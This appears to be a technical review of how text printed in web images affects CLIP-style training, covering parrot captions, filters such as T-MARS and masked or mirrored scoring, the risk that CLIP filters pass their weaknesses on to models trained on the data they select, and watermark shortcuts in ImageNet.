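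Text matching requires software that can read. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, used only a text detector, which locates text without reading it. Working at Apple with 1.1 billion image-text pairs, mostly from the web, they found text in about 40% of the images.

They tested two ways of using the detector. One dropped every image with text, which left about 0.7 billion pairs. The other kept all the images but blurred the text until people couldn't read it. For comparison, they also trained on the full set and on a random 0.7 billion pairs. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so they could use the random set to measure how much of any change came from having fewer pairs.

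To test whether the models still responded to misleading words, Cao and colleagues built ImageNet-Atr from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's evaluation set. They used 1% of the photographs to find the class that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 most often confused with each class. If the model made no mistakes on a class, they chose the class whose name had the most similar text embedding. They then printed the wrong class name at a random position on each photograph.

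| Training set for ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | ImageNet-Atr |
|---|---|---|
| Full set, 1.1 billion | 68.66% | 35.73% |
| Random sample, 0.7 billion | 68.18% | 35.72% |
| Text blurred, 1.1 billion | 68.34% | 45.78% |
| No detected text, 0.7 billion | 70.77% | 68.78% |

OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 68.35% on the plain photographs and 31.65% on ImageNet-Atr. The model trained without text images lost only 2 points when the words were added. This small drop suggests that the words cover very little of what a model needs to classify the photographs, and that the other models lost accuracy mainly because they read the words.

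Blurring the text helped much less than dropping the images that contained it, probably for two reasons. A blurred book cover still has its title as the caption, so the pair becomes little better than a mislabelled one. Blurring also requires the detector to find every word in an image, whereas dropping the image requires it to find only one.

With the larger ViT-L/14, dropping text images improved ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points over training on the full set, compared with 2.1 points for ViT-B/16. It still protected against misleading words, with 74.55% accuracy on ImageNet-Atr against 41.50% for the full set. Builders of large models might therefore drop text images for robustness, but they are unlikely to gain much accuracy on ordinary photographs.

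Lin and colleagues applied the same idea to LAION-2B. They dropped every image with detected text, then kept pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and an aesthetic score above 0.45. They then removed near-duplicates, which left 107 million pairs. Because they removed images with text before applying the CLIP threshold, a printed caption could help a pair pass only if the text detector had missed it.

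| | Lin and colleagues' model | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP | Unfiltered DataComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 107 million | 400 million | 2 billion | 1.28 billion |
| Score between a typed word and its picture | 0.163 | 0.317 | 0.368 | 0.338 |
| ImageNet | 52.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% | 45.9% |
| Retrieval | 42.1% | 50.1% | 56.0% | 41.9% |
| Average of 38 tasks | 44.3% | 52.5% | 56.5% | 43.7% |

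The new model responds much less to printed words, but its ImageNet accuracy is 10.7 points below CLIP's. This gap can't be attributed to removing text alone, because the model also had about a quarter as many training pairs. It slightly outperformed a model trained on twelve times as many unfiltered pairs, though its other filters may partly explain this. Cao and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about the effect of removing text, because it compares datasets of equal size.

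Dropping all text makes a model worse at finding images by the words in them. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another image-text model, on 3 million random pairs and on 3 million pairs without detected text. Training on the pairs without detected text lowered Recall@1 for image search from 56.3% to 31.8% on TextCaps, which tests reading, and raised it from 48.9% to 50.0% on COCO. Cao and colleagues accept this loss and recommend a separate text-recognition system for reading.

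### T-MARS: hiding text only during scoring

Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS, short for Text-Masking and Re-Scoring, to save useful pictures that also contain matching words. It has five steps:

1. Run a text detector on each image to find the areas with text.
2. Fill each area with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. Compute the CLIP score between the filled image and the original caption.
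4. Keep the half of the pairs with the highest scores.
5. Train the new model on the original images from those pairs, with their text intact.

If m(x) is image x with its text filled in, the rule is

keep (x, t) if s(m(x), t) ≥ median of s(m(xⱼ), tⱼ) over all pairs j

Maini and colleagues estimate that text matching takes about ten times as much computation as masking, because software has to read the words. The software also misreads some text, and they show several images that text matching kept for this reason even though their text repeats the caption.

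They checked both methods on the 500 LAION pairs that they had sorted by hand.

| What matches the caption | Pairs | Kept by T-MARS | Kept by text matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, no text in image | 234 (46.7%) | 67% | 99% |
| Picture, with unrelated text | 49 (9.8%) | 71% | 89% |
| Picture and text | 96 (19.1%) | 48% | 22% |
| Text only | 103 (20.7%) | 7% | 8% |
| Nothing | 18 (3.7%) | 29% | 100% |

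T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 text-only pairs, as it was mainly designed to do. It kept 46 of the 96 pairs in which both picture and text matched, while text matching kept 21. T-MARS also discarded 76 of the 234 pairs with a matching picture and no text.

Most of these losses come from the rule of keeping exactly half of the pairs. The sample has 379 pairs with a matching picture, so even a perfect ranking would discard 129 of them to keep 250. T-MARS discarded about 140. A looser threshold would keep many of them, but Maini and colleagues tried keeping 50%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the pairs and found that 50% produced the best models.

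T-MARS removed pictures with matching text more often than pictures with unrelated text. A likely reason is that part of the caption describes only the words in the picture. For example, when the title is masked on a Superman book captioned "I can read: Superman", the image still shows Superman, but nothing in it matches "I can read". Damage from masking is unlikely to be the main reason, because T-MARS masked both kinds of picture.

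In a test on 64 million LAION pairs, masking made filtering by CLIP score more effective. A model with a ResNet-50 image encoder reached 26.3% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on all the pairs, 25.7% when trained on the top half by ordinary CLIP score, and 32.5% when trained on the top half by T-MARS's masked score. Both filters kept the same number of pairs, so the improvement must come from which pairs T-MARS selected.

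Text matching reached 29.1% in the same test, but this result may understate how well the method can work. It removed only 13.6% of this pool, compared with about 35% of the hand-sorted sample. Radenovic and colleagues' own version removed 32% of the pairs it checked. Better text recognition might have narrowed the gap, but it would have required more computation.

### Results on DataComp medium

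The medium level of DataComp is a more standard comparison. Every entrant filters the same 128 million pairs, then trains the same ViT-B/32 model on 128 million examples, repeating pairs if necessary. Here, Maini and colleagues kept pairs with a masked score of at least 0.281 instead of the top half.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | ImageNet variants | VTAB | Retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
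| None | 128M | 17.6% | 15.2% | 25.9% | 21.9% | 25.8% |
| Basic rules | 30M | 22.6% | 19.3% | 28.4% | 25.1% | 28.5% |
| LAION's rules | 13M | 23.0% | 19.8% | 30.7% | 23.3% | 29.2% |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 38M | 27.3% | 23.0% | 33.8% | 25.1% | 32.8% |
| Text matching | 34M | 29.4% | 24.7% | 34.4% | 26.0% | 34.3% |
| T-MARS | 25M | 33.0% | 27.0% | 36.3% | 29.4% | 36.1% |
| T-MARS and C-RHO | 15M | 30.3% | 24.9% | 34.9% | 25.3% | 35.7% |
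| T-MARS and C-SSFT | 23M | 33.8% | 27.4% | 37.1% | 28.5% | 36.2% |

VTAB is a collection of image tasks, from recognising flowers to classifying satellite photographs. Maini and colleagues also developed two other filters, C-SSFT and C-RHO, to find mislabelled or less useful pairs. The combined rows contain only pairs that passed both filters.

T-MARS alone gained 5.7 points over CLIP-score filtering on ImageNet, from 27.3% to 33.0%. The 6.5-point gain that the paper's abstract reports for T-MARS came from combining it with C-SSFT.

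T-MARS improved retrieval by 4.3 points over CLIP-score filtering, from 25.1% to 29.4%. The paper's table also wrongly lists CLIP-score filtering's retrieval score as 32.8%, which makes T-MARS look worse. That figure is the filter's average over all 38 tasks, repeated in the retrieval column, and the three filters above it have the same error. The 25.1% comes from the original results from Gadre and colleagues, which the table here uses.

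An improvement in retrieval makes sense, because the retrieval tasks include COCO and Flickr30k, where few images contain text and the captions describe the scene. Still, some filters that improve classification make retrieval worse. Adding C-SSFT to T-MARS raised ImageNet accuracy but lowered retrieval by 0.9 points. When Gadre and colleagues combined CLIP scores with a preference for images similar to ImageNet's, ImageNet accuracy rose from 27.3% to 29.7% and retrieval fell from 25.1% to 23.1%. Very selective filters may remove the variety that retrieval needs, whether or not they deal with text.

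*CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024) provides an independent check of T-MARS. It retrained models on the roughly 110 million pairs still available online, using T-MARS's list of selected pairs.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, top 30% | 33M | 26.4% | 24.5% | 32.2% |
| CLIP score, top 20% | 22M | 25.4% | 22.0% | 31.0% |
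| T-MARS | 22M | 30.8% | 25.4% | 34.1% |

T-MARS beat the better CLIP-score filter by 4.4 points on ImageNet but only 0.9 on retrieval. It beat the CLIP-score filter that kept the same number of pairs by 5.4 points on ImageNet and 3.4 on retrieval. T-MARS therefore still helped, though somewhat less than in the original results.

### Mirrored images and the problem of digits

*The Devil is in the Details* proposes mirroring each image from left to right before scoring it, which hides text with less computation because it needs no text detector. OpenAI didn't mirror images when it trained CLIP, so the model is bad at reading backwards text, but it can still recognise mirrored objects such as dogs. Scores from mirrored images selected better training data than scores from the original images.

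*The Devil is in the Details* also lists masked scoring among the methods that didn't work well in its own tests, which conflicts with the T-MARS results. In the independent comparison, its full method reached 31.0% on ImageNet, almost the same as T-MARS. But that method also removes duplicates and favours images similar to the test tasks, among other steps, so the result doesn't show whether mirroring is as good as masking.

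The same paper suggested that CLIP-score filtering may discard many images containing digits, so it used another model to find 1.6 million such images and added them back. Average accuracy on two digit-recognition tests rose from 12.2% to 30.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 31.8%.

This shows that a small number of suitable images can restore a skill, but not that the filter had destroyed it. The model trained before any image-text filtering scored 8.9% on digits, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing, and the score rose slightly to 10.6% after the filter.

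In *Devil in the Number*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection, that T-MARS cleans only the image, while numbers in the caption can also distort the score. In their example, CLIP scores a photograph of a Samsung phone higher with the wrong model number than with the right one, and lowest with no number. Caption text such as "(View 18 of 50)" might also cause a filter to reject a good pair.

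Their filter deletes bracketed text and any word containing a number from the caption, computes the score, and then trains on the original caption. The results on DataComp's small level, with 12.8 million pairs, were mixed:

| Share of pairs kept | ImageNet, ordinary CLIP score | ImageNet, numbers removed for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.03% | 4.83% |
| 40% | 4.48% | 4.64% |
| 50% | 4.19% | 4.39% |

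The largest difference is 0.2 points, and the best result came from the ordinary score. Xu and colleagues also scored the edited captions with an OpenCLIP model, whereas DataComp's standard scores come from OpenAI's CLIP model. If they used those standard scores for comparison, the choice of model might explain even these small differences. The objection is reasonable in principle, but this experiment gives little reason to add the step.

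### What leading filters do in 2025 and 2026

T-MARS has had less influence on recent filters than its results might suggest, partly because of the computation it requires. *ReSpec* (2025), a filter for continuous streams of video and text, rules out masking as too computationally demanding for that purpose. Filters that learn which pairs are useful have also outperformed T-MARS on DataComp without a separate step for text.

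*Filter Like You Test* (Shechter and Carmon, 2025) trains a scoring model and a CLIP model together. The scoring model assigns a weight to each image-text pair in a batch, and the CLIP model takes one training step with those weights. The program then tests the updated CLIP model on labelled ImageNet photographs and adjusts the scoring model to give more weight to pairs that helped.

Their best method learns to combine 12 scores, many of them from earlier filters, and repeats the most valuable pairs more often during training. It reached 40.1% on ImageNet at the medium level, against 33.0% for T-MARS. Average accuracy over the 38 tasks differed less, at 37.5% against 36.1%, which is unsurprising because the filter learns from ImageNet.

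None of the 12 scores comes from detecting or masking text. However, the learned combination gives ordinary CLIP scores low weights, 0.08 and 0.21. The largest weight, 0.80, goes to a score from a data filtering network (DFN), a CLIP-type model trained to choose good pairs. Text-only pairs probably do little to help a model recognise ImageNet photographs, so the method may learn to avoid many of them anyway. But we can't tell from its accuracy whether it does, or whether the resulting models are less easily misled by words.

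The filter in *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* is less likely to solve the problem by itself. It lowers a pair's score if the image or caption also matches many other items in the batch, which penalises vague captions. A printed book title matches almost nothing except its own caption, so the pair would probably keep its high score. The best version of the filter also favours images similar to those in the test tasks, which might exclude some book covers. That version reached 32.4% on ImageNet, compared with 30.8% for T-MARS in the same comparison.

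Another approach replaces CLIP with a multimodal language model that judges the quality of each pair. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that its classifier, UniFilter, helped retrieval in particular, and suggests that UniFilter may favour fluent, readable captions. If so, it could remove lists of keywords and product codes but still keep a parrot caption that is a well-written slogan.

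DataComp gives researchers little incentive to check whether text in images misleads their models. Its 38 tasks include a few that involve reading, such as recognising digits, but none that adds misleading words to photographs, as ImageNet-Atr does. A filter can therefore lead the rankings even if the models trained on its data are as easy to mislead as the original CLIP. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) still evaluates its filter on these 38 tasks.

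Automated curation agents may have even less information about the text in images. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, the agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, writes filters that use the metadata supplied with DataComp. Gadre and colleagues list captions, image sizes, CLIP embeddings and CLIP scores among that metadata, but not in-image text. An agent could still use an image's embedding to estimate how much text the image contains, as PicCollage's classifier does. That would take far less compute than running a text detector on every image, but it wouldn't show whether the text matches the caption.

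Rewriting the captions avoids the choice between keeping and dropping a pair. If a captioning model describes a book cover as "a red book with a drawing of a sheep", the picture becomes useful even though the original caption only repeated the title. This works only if the model describes the picture instead of copying the title. Maini and colleagues compared T-MARS with an earlier method that replaced web captions with generated ones. Average performance was similar, and T-MARS did more than 2 points better on ImageNet without having to generate new captions.

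Rewritten captions are especially common in training data for image generators, where text in the picture can be valuable. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) combines them with a text detector. It estimates how much of each image contains text, giving more weight to areas detected with higher confidence. It then keeps images with very little text or a great deal, and drops those in between. This is meant to leave either clean pictures or lettering large and clear enough for a generator to learn from, so a poster that T-MARS would probably reject could be a good training example here.

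## What models learn from text-heavy training data

Filters that remove text-heavy pairs often improve a model, but they usually change the training set in other ways too. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of text more directly by training CLIP models from scratch on equally large subsets of LAION-2B that differed in how much text the images contained. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for two image encoders.

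| Training images | ResNet-50, 3M pairs | ResNet-50, 12M pairs | ViT-B, 3M pairs | ViT-B, 12M pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% | 36.0% | 13.1% | 31.4% |
| No text | 22.8% | 40.9% | 16.2% | 37.0% |
| Text in every image | 7.1% | 12.9% | 5.2% | 12.9% |

A ResNet-50 trained on 12 million images with text did worse than one trained on 3 million random images. At 12 million pairs, leaving out images with text raised accuracy by 4.9 points over a random sample, but retrieval improved much less, from 35.4% to 36.1%.

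Some of the images with text were probably useful for training. About 45% of LAION-2B images have no text, so a random sample of 12 million includes about 5.4 million of them. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of the data, the results for 3 million and 12 million images without text suggest that 5.4 million would give about 30% accuracy. The random sample reached 36.0%, so the 6.6 million pairs with text probably helped. This rough estimate suggests that only some of the pairs with text do damage.

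### Captions that repeat the text

Lin and colleagues next used only images with text, and sorted them by the share of caption words that also appeared in the image. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Caption words found in the image | 3M pairs | 12M pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 34.9% |
| At least 30% | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| At least 50% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| At least 80% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| All | 1.2% | 1.7% |

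When the captions didn't repeat the text in the images, the model did almost as well as one trained on a random sample. Most of the harm therefore comes from pairs whose captions do repeat that text, known as parrot captions.

There are two possible reasons. Reading may be enough to match these images to their captions, so training does little to teach the model to recognise objects. Or the images may show little of what the captions describe, especially when the whole caption is printed in the image. Sorting images by the words they share with their captions can't distinguish between these explanations.

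Text did much less harm in CC12M, where captions repeat fewer of the printed words. A ResNet-50 trained on 3 million CC12M pairs reached 20.5% when the pairs were sampled at random, 20.6% when no image contained text and 16.1% when every image did. The last model still learned to read, with an average similarity of 0.220 between a typed word and a picture of that word, compared with 0.121 for the model trained on images without text. A model can therefore become better at reading without losing most of its ability to recognise objects.

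### Higher CLIP scores and worse training data

The most important result for filtering comes from a third way of choosing subsets. For each pair, Lin and colleagues measured how much the CLIP score depended on text:

d = s(x, t) − s(m(x), t)

Here m(x) is the image with its text removed and the gaps filled in. A large d means that removing the text removes most of the score. They trained on subsets with increasingly large d, again using a ResNet-50.

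| Dependence on text, d | Mean CLIP score | ImageNet, 3M pairs | ImageNet, 12M pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0.319 | 18.1% | 32.7% |
| At least 0 | 0.339 | 12.6% | 24.5% |
| At least 0.1 | 0.351 | 4.1% | 7.8% |
| At least 0.2 | 0.360 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| At least 0.3 | 0.376 | 0.9% | 1.6% |

The mean CLIP score rises from 0.319 to 0.376 while accuracy at 3 million pairs falls from 18.1% to 0.9%, not far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. A filter that used this score would rank the subsets in reverse order of the accuracy of models trained on them.

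The pictures themselves also contribute little to the scores in the last row. If every pair's score drops by at least 0.3 when the text is removed, the mean score without text is at most 0.076. LAION's threshold of 0.28 would reject almost all of these pairs if the filter covered the text before scoring them. Raising the threshold without covering the text would make the problem worse, because a cut-off of 0.35 is below the mean for the last row but above the mean for the first.

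CLIP scores are still useful for filtering raw web data. Gadre and colleagues started with 1.28 billion unfiltered image-caption pairs from the web and raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 57.8% by keeping the 30% with the highest scores. Many captions in a raw web collection have nothing to do with their images, and CLIP scores are a good way to find these pairs. An earlier CLIP filter had already removed most of them from LAION, which probably explains why Maini and colleagues gained nothing by keeping only the higher-scoring half of a LAION sample.

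### Adding one kind of pair at a time

Another experiment by Maini and colleagues helps distinguish between the two explanations for the harm from parrot captions. They started with 180,000 pairs from ImageNet-Captions, which supplies ImageNet photographs with their titles and other metadata. They then added pairs of a single type and measured how accuracy changed.

For pairs with a useful picture, the researchers made three versions of the same photographs: plain, with the title printed on top, and with four words from an unrelated LAION caption printed on top. For pairs without a useful picture, they kept the captions but replaced the photographs with random images from another dataset. They printed the title on some of these images, so that only the printed text matched the caption, and left the rest mislabelled.

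Each ViT-B/32 image encoder trained for 600 steps, and the results are averages over three runs. The test was Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Maini and colleagues define the utility of a type of pair as

U = change in accuracy / number of added pairs, in millions

| Type of pair added | Utility |
|---|---|
| Useful picture with matching text | +0.27 |
| Useful picture with unrelated text | +0.24 |
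| Useful picture without text | +0.23 |
| Mislabelled | −0.80 |
| Text-only match | −0.89 |

Accuracy here is presumably a fraction between 0 and 1, since a change of 0.89 percentage points per million pairs would be far too small to detect at this scale. If so, adding 90,000 text-only pairs lowers accuracy by 0.89 × 0.09 ≈ 0.08, or about 8 percentage points.

Pairs whose captions matched only the text in the image were about as harmful as mislabelled pairs, while useful pictures helped by similar amounts with or without text. This suggests that the main problem with parrot captions in LAION is the lack of a matching picture. Maini and colleagues sorted 500 pairs by hand and found 199 whose captions matched text in the image. In 103 of those, the text was the only match. The share is probably even larger among pairs whose captions consist mostly of printed words.

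Part of the harm came from using the same number of training steps in every run, so that each useless pair took the place of a useful one. This would also help explain why two quite different kinds of bad pair did similar damage.

Maini and colleagues conclude that removing bad pairs helps about three times as much as adding good ones, but this ratio depends on the starting dataset. They measured the effect of bad pairs by adding them to a clean set, and the effect of good pairs by adding them to a set in which a third of the pairs were text-only. They included the text-only pairs because the model otherwise treated the printed words as noise. In this experiment, then, the model learned to use printed words only when some pairs gave it no other way to match the image with its caption.

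The experiment's result for useful pictures with matching text may be too favourable to apply to LAION as a whole. Its captions contained a title and metadata, but only the title appeared in the image, so the picture could still help the model match the rest of the caption. If the entire caption were printed on the photograph, the picture might matter less during training.

### The benefit for tasks that require reading

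ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model can read a sign or a product label. In Lin and colleagues' BLIP experiments, removing text from the training data made a model worse at finding images by the words in them. The experiments also covered captioning and question answering. The researchers trained each model on 3 million image-text pairs and then fine-tuned it for the task being tested. They scored captioning with CIDEr, which measures how closely a generated caption agrees with captions written by people.

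| Test | Random sample | No text | Text in every image | d of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, general questions | 71.1% | 71.2% | 68.9% | 64.2% |
| COCO, captioning (CIDEr) | 115.6 | 116.2 | 108.9 | 95.3 |
| COCO, image search | 48.9% | 50.0% | 42.9% | 26.6% |
| TextVQA, questions about text | 15.4% | 13.7% | 19.1% | 18.4% |
| TextCaps, captioning (CIDEr) | 53.7 | 41.5 | 92.1 | 91.1 |
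| TextCaps, image search | 56.3% | 31.8% | 70.1% | 60.1% |

Training only on images with text raised scores on all three reading tests and lowered them on all three tests of ordinary questions. These drops were much smaller than the ImageNet drops in the CLIP experiments, perhaps because fine-tuning taught the model to use the picture again.

A model trained on the pairs most dependent on text did worse on all six tests than one trained on a plain selection of images with text. A milder rule, which kept pairs with d of at least 0, gave 18.8% on TextVQA, 3.4 points above the random sample, and 70.0% on VQAv2, about 1 point below it. Lin and colleagues conclude that parrot captions can help with reading tasks if developers mix the data carefully.

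### Training data for models that need to read

Developers of current vision-language models usually want them to read text in images, because people use them for charts, forms and screenshots. Many developers add data made to teach reading instead of relying on web captions. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) describes a model whose early training includes natural scenes with words rendered onto them, and images made from web pages. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) describes a specialised reading model trained on 70% text-recognition data, 20% general image data and 10% plain text.

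*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows that an image encoder can learn to read text without captions. The researchers trained encoders with 2 billion parameters only on web images, using the full collection, the 50.3% of images that contained text, or the 1.3% that showed charts, tables or documents. Each training run used 2 billion examples, so each image in the smallest set appeared about 77 times. They then connected each encoder to the same type of language model and tested it on questions about images.

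| Encoder and training images | Text and charts | General questions | Questions focused on visual detail | Average of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 36.1 | 72.2 | 55.0 | 53.0 |
| No captions, all images | 26.8 | 72.8 | 56.4 | 50.8 |
| No captions, images with text | 33.2 | 73.0 | 55.6 | 53.4 |
| No captions, charts and documents | 40.4 | 70.7 | 56.2 | 53.7 |

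In Fan and colleagues' experiments, training on text-heavy images improved reading with little loss elsewhere, unlike in Lin and colleagues' CLIP experiments. One likely reason is that Fan and colleagues trained without captions, so the model couldn't match images to captions by reading words instead of recognising the picture. The tests also differed. Fan and colleagues trained a language model to use the features, while Lin and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy directly from CLIP's scores. The results therefore don't show that a CLIP model could be trained safely on the same selection of images.

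Models that do well on text-recognition tests may still not use that skill in other tasks. *SimpleOCR* (2026) addresses this problem by printing questions inside the training images, so the model has to read them before it can answer. This improved results on five benchmarks, mostly of visual mathematics, by 5.4% over the original model.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and rely on words they should ignore. Westerhoff and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaVA 1.6, which combines an OpenAI CLIP encoder with a language model, on their photographs of objects beside misleading notes. The encoder alone chose the correct object over the word on the note in only 33.9% of cases. LLaVA did so in 58.4% of cases with a 7-billion-parameter language model and in 84.9% with a 34-billion-parameter one. The encoder's features must therefore still contain enough information to identify most of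 the objects.

An encoder that is harder to mislead doesn't necessarily make the whole system harder to mislead. Westerhoff and colleagues retrained LLaVA with an encoder whose accuracy fell by 25 points instead of 65 when photographs contained misleading notes. The retrained model did no better on those photographs and did worse on other tests. Cleaner training data for the encoder may have a similarly limited effect once a language model uses its output.

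### Comparing CLIP with OpenCLIP

CLIP's bias towards text could also spread through the data it filters. OpenAI's CLIP selected the pairs in LAION-2B, and OpenCLIP models learned from those pairs. If the filter favours parrot captions, the new models may rely on text even more and become worse filters.

Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's ViT-B/32 averaged 0.317 on pictures of single words, while the OpenCLIP version averaged 0.368. They conclude that OpenCLIP is more biased towards text, but the two models differ in much more than the use of a CLIP filter.

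| | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 400 million | About 2.3 billion |
| Selection | Captions containing listed words | CLIP score and English captions |
| Training examples, with repeats | About 13 billion | About 34 billion |
| Batch size | 32,768 | About 79,000 |
| Similarity of word and picture of word | 0.317 | 0.368 |
| Correct object despite a misleading note | 60.8% | 74.7% |

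According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), the list of terms for OpenAI's data included common words, word pairs and names from Wikipedia and WordNet. OpenCLIP trained longer on more data, which could have improved its ability to read text in images even without a CLIP filter.

The last row, from Westerhoff and colleagues, reverses the ranking. OpenCLIP gives a higher score to pictures of words, but misleading words cause errors less often. These results are compatible because a model may get better at reading but improve even more at recognising objects. Similarity scores from different models also aren't strictly comparable.

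A model trained on unfiltered DataComp pairs has a higher similarity for words (0.338) than OpenAI's CLIP, but it identifies the object despite the note in 88.7% of cases. Because the two measures can diverge this much, the difference between 0.317 and 0.368 is weak evidence of a feedback loop.

### The same web pairs with different filters

DataComp is a much better test because it holds the pool and the training method constant. Each model in the next table is a ViT-B/16 trained on 1.28 billion examples from the same pool of 1.28 billion web image-text pairs. If the filter kept fewer pairs than that, they were repeated during training. Gadre and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy, and Westerhoff and colleagues tested the models on photographs, first with the note's text covered and then with it visible.

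| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Text covered | Text visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28B | 45.9% | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| Basic rules | 298M | 51.6% | 98.6% | 90.1% |
| Captions with ImageNet class names | 317M | 56.1% | 98.4% | 91.8% |
| Images similar to ImageNet's | 293M | 57.2% | 98.5% | 91.0% |
| LAION's rules | 130M | 55.3% | 97.6% | 79.2% |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 384M | 57.8% | 98.5% | 71.2% |

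The models trained on data from the two filters that use CLIP scores were the easiest to mislead. Better object recognition can't explain this. The model trained on images similar to ImageNet's was almost as accurate on ImageNet as the one trained on the top 30% by CLIP score, but the notes lowered its accuracy by only 7 points, compared with 27 for the other model. The ImageNet-similarity filter also used CLIP, but only to compare images with other images. The problem therefore seems to come from scoring images against captions, not from using CLIP embeddings in general.

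The scoring model may matter too. LAION's rules use OpenAI's ViT-B/32, while the top-30% filter used the larger ViT-L/14, which picks the correct object in only 40.1% of the photographs with notes. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passes this weakness on to models trained on the data it selects. The two filters aren't exactly comparable, because LAION's rules also select English captions and kept fewer pairs.

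Results with a larger pool of 12.8 billion pairs support part of this account. A ViT-L/14 trained without a filter chose the correct object in 74.7% of the photographs with notes, compared with 57.6% for one trained on data filtered by ViT-L/14 score. But the model trained on data filtered by LAION's rules scored 74.9%, so those rules did no harm on this test at the larger scale.

### Whether the effect grows with each generation

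These experiments show one step of the feedback loop, from a filter to the model trained on its output. They don't show that the effect grows when the new model becomes the next filter. The first step from OpenAI's CLIP to OpenCLIP shows no sign of growth, because OpenCLIP models are less easily misled by notes than OpenAI's. OpenAI's CLIP also became easy to mislead even though none of its training data was filtered with CLIP.

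Whether the share of text-heavy pairs grows from one dataset to the next depends partly on whether builders start from the unfiltered web or from already filtered data. Suppose 40% of web pairs contain text, and a CLIP filter passes them twice as often as other pairs, so their share rises to 57%. If the next builder filters the unfiltered web with an equally biased model, the share is again 57%. If the builder instead applies that model to the already filtered data, the share rises to 73%, and a third round would bring it to 84%.

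Some training data is filtered with CLIP more than once. The training data for *MiniCPM-V 4.5* include LAION-2B, which had already been filtered with CLIP, and the model's developers used CLIP again to remove irrelevant pairs from their caption data. This second filter may have removed too few LAION pairs to have much effect. The developers also rewrote some of the captions, which could have made them less dependent on words printed in the images.

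Hong and colleagues warn that a CLIP filter may recreate the mix of data on which OpenAI trained CLIP. They can't confirm this without seeing that data, but they advise against using CLIP to filter future training sets. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* describes a similar risk, that a model selecting its own training data tends to choose examples that confirm what it has already learned. The paper's method mixes in other data to keep the selection from narrowing. A builder could check whether such mixing works for text in images by testing each new model on images with misleading notes before using it as a filter.

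## Watermarks, logos and stock-photo text in datasets and image generators

A stock agency's watermark gives a model little help in matching a particular image to its caption, because it appears on a huge number of unrelated photographs whose captions rarely mention it. A book's title helps more, since it appears on the cover and usually in the caption too. A model can still learn to treat a watermark or logo as a sign of one kind of picture if it appears more often with that kind than with others.

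Maini and colleagues sorted LAION pairs by hand and found unrelated text on 9.8% of them, which can lower a pair's CLIP score. Lin and colleagues give a watermark and the name "EMILY" on a bag as examples of such distracting text. They also note that a caption can be about a brand's logo or slogan, so removing all such marks would remove some useful content.

### How a repeated mark becomes a cue

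Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a cardboard box, and a watermark appears on 30% of the boxes but only 1% of everything else. With no other information about an image, the watermark raises the probability of a box from 0.1% to about 3%, multiplying the odds by 30. In a zero-shot labeller with the scale α at 100, multiplying the odds by 30 corresponds to a change of about 0.034 (ln 30 / 100) in the difference between two CLIP scores. That change could decide between "box" and "crate" when their scores are close, but it would often be too small to make the labeller label a clear photograph of a lighthouse as a box.

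Many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, report that these watermarks give the names of carton factories or their contacts. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that earlier work had found that VGG16, an older image classifier, used the watermark to recognise cartons. Many of the same photographs have a domain name or a date in the bottom right corner.

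None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's evaluation set has the watermark. ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, gets only 48% of them right, compared with 76% over all classes. To test whether the watermark was responsible, Li and colleagues added a half-transparent one, with the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, to every evaluation photograph. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

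| Model | Training data | Accuracy, plain | Change with watermark | Change on carton photographs | Change in average probability of "carton", all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's pairs | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 | +0.03 |
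| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |

With the watermark, ResNet-50 recognised 88% of the cartons. It also started to see cartons elsewhere, and labelled a goldfish as one.

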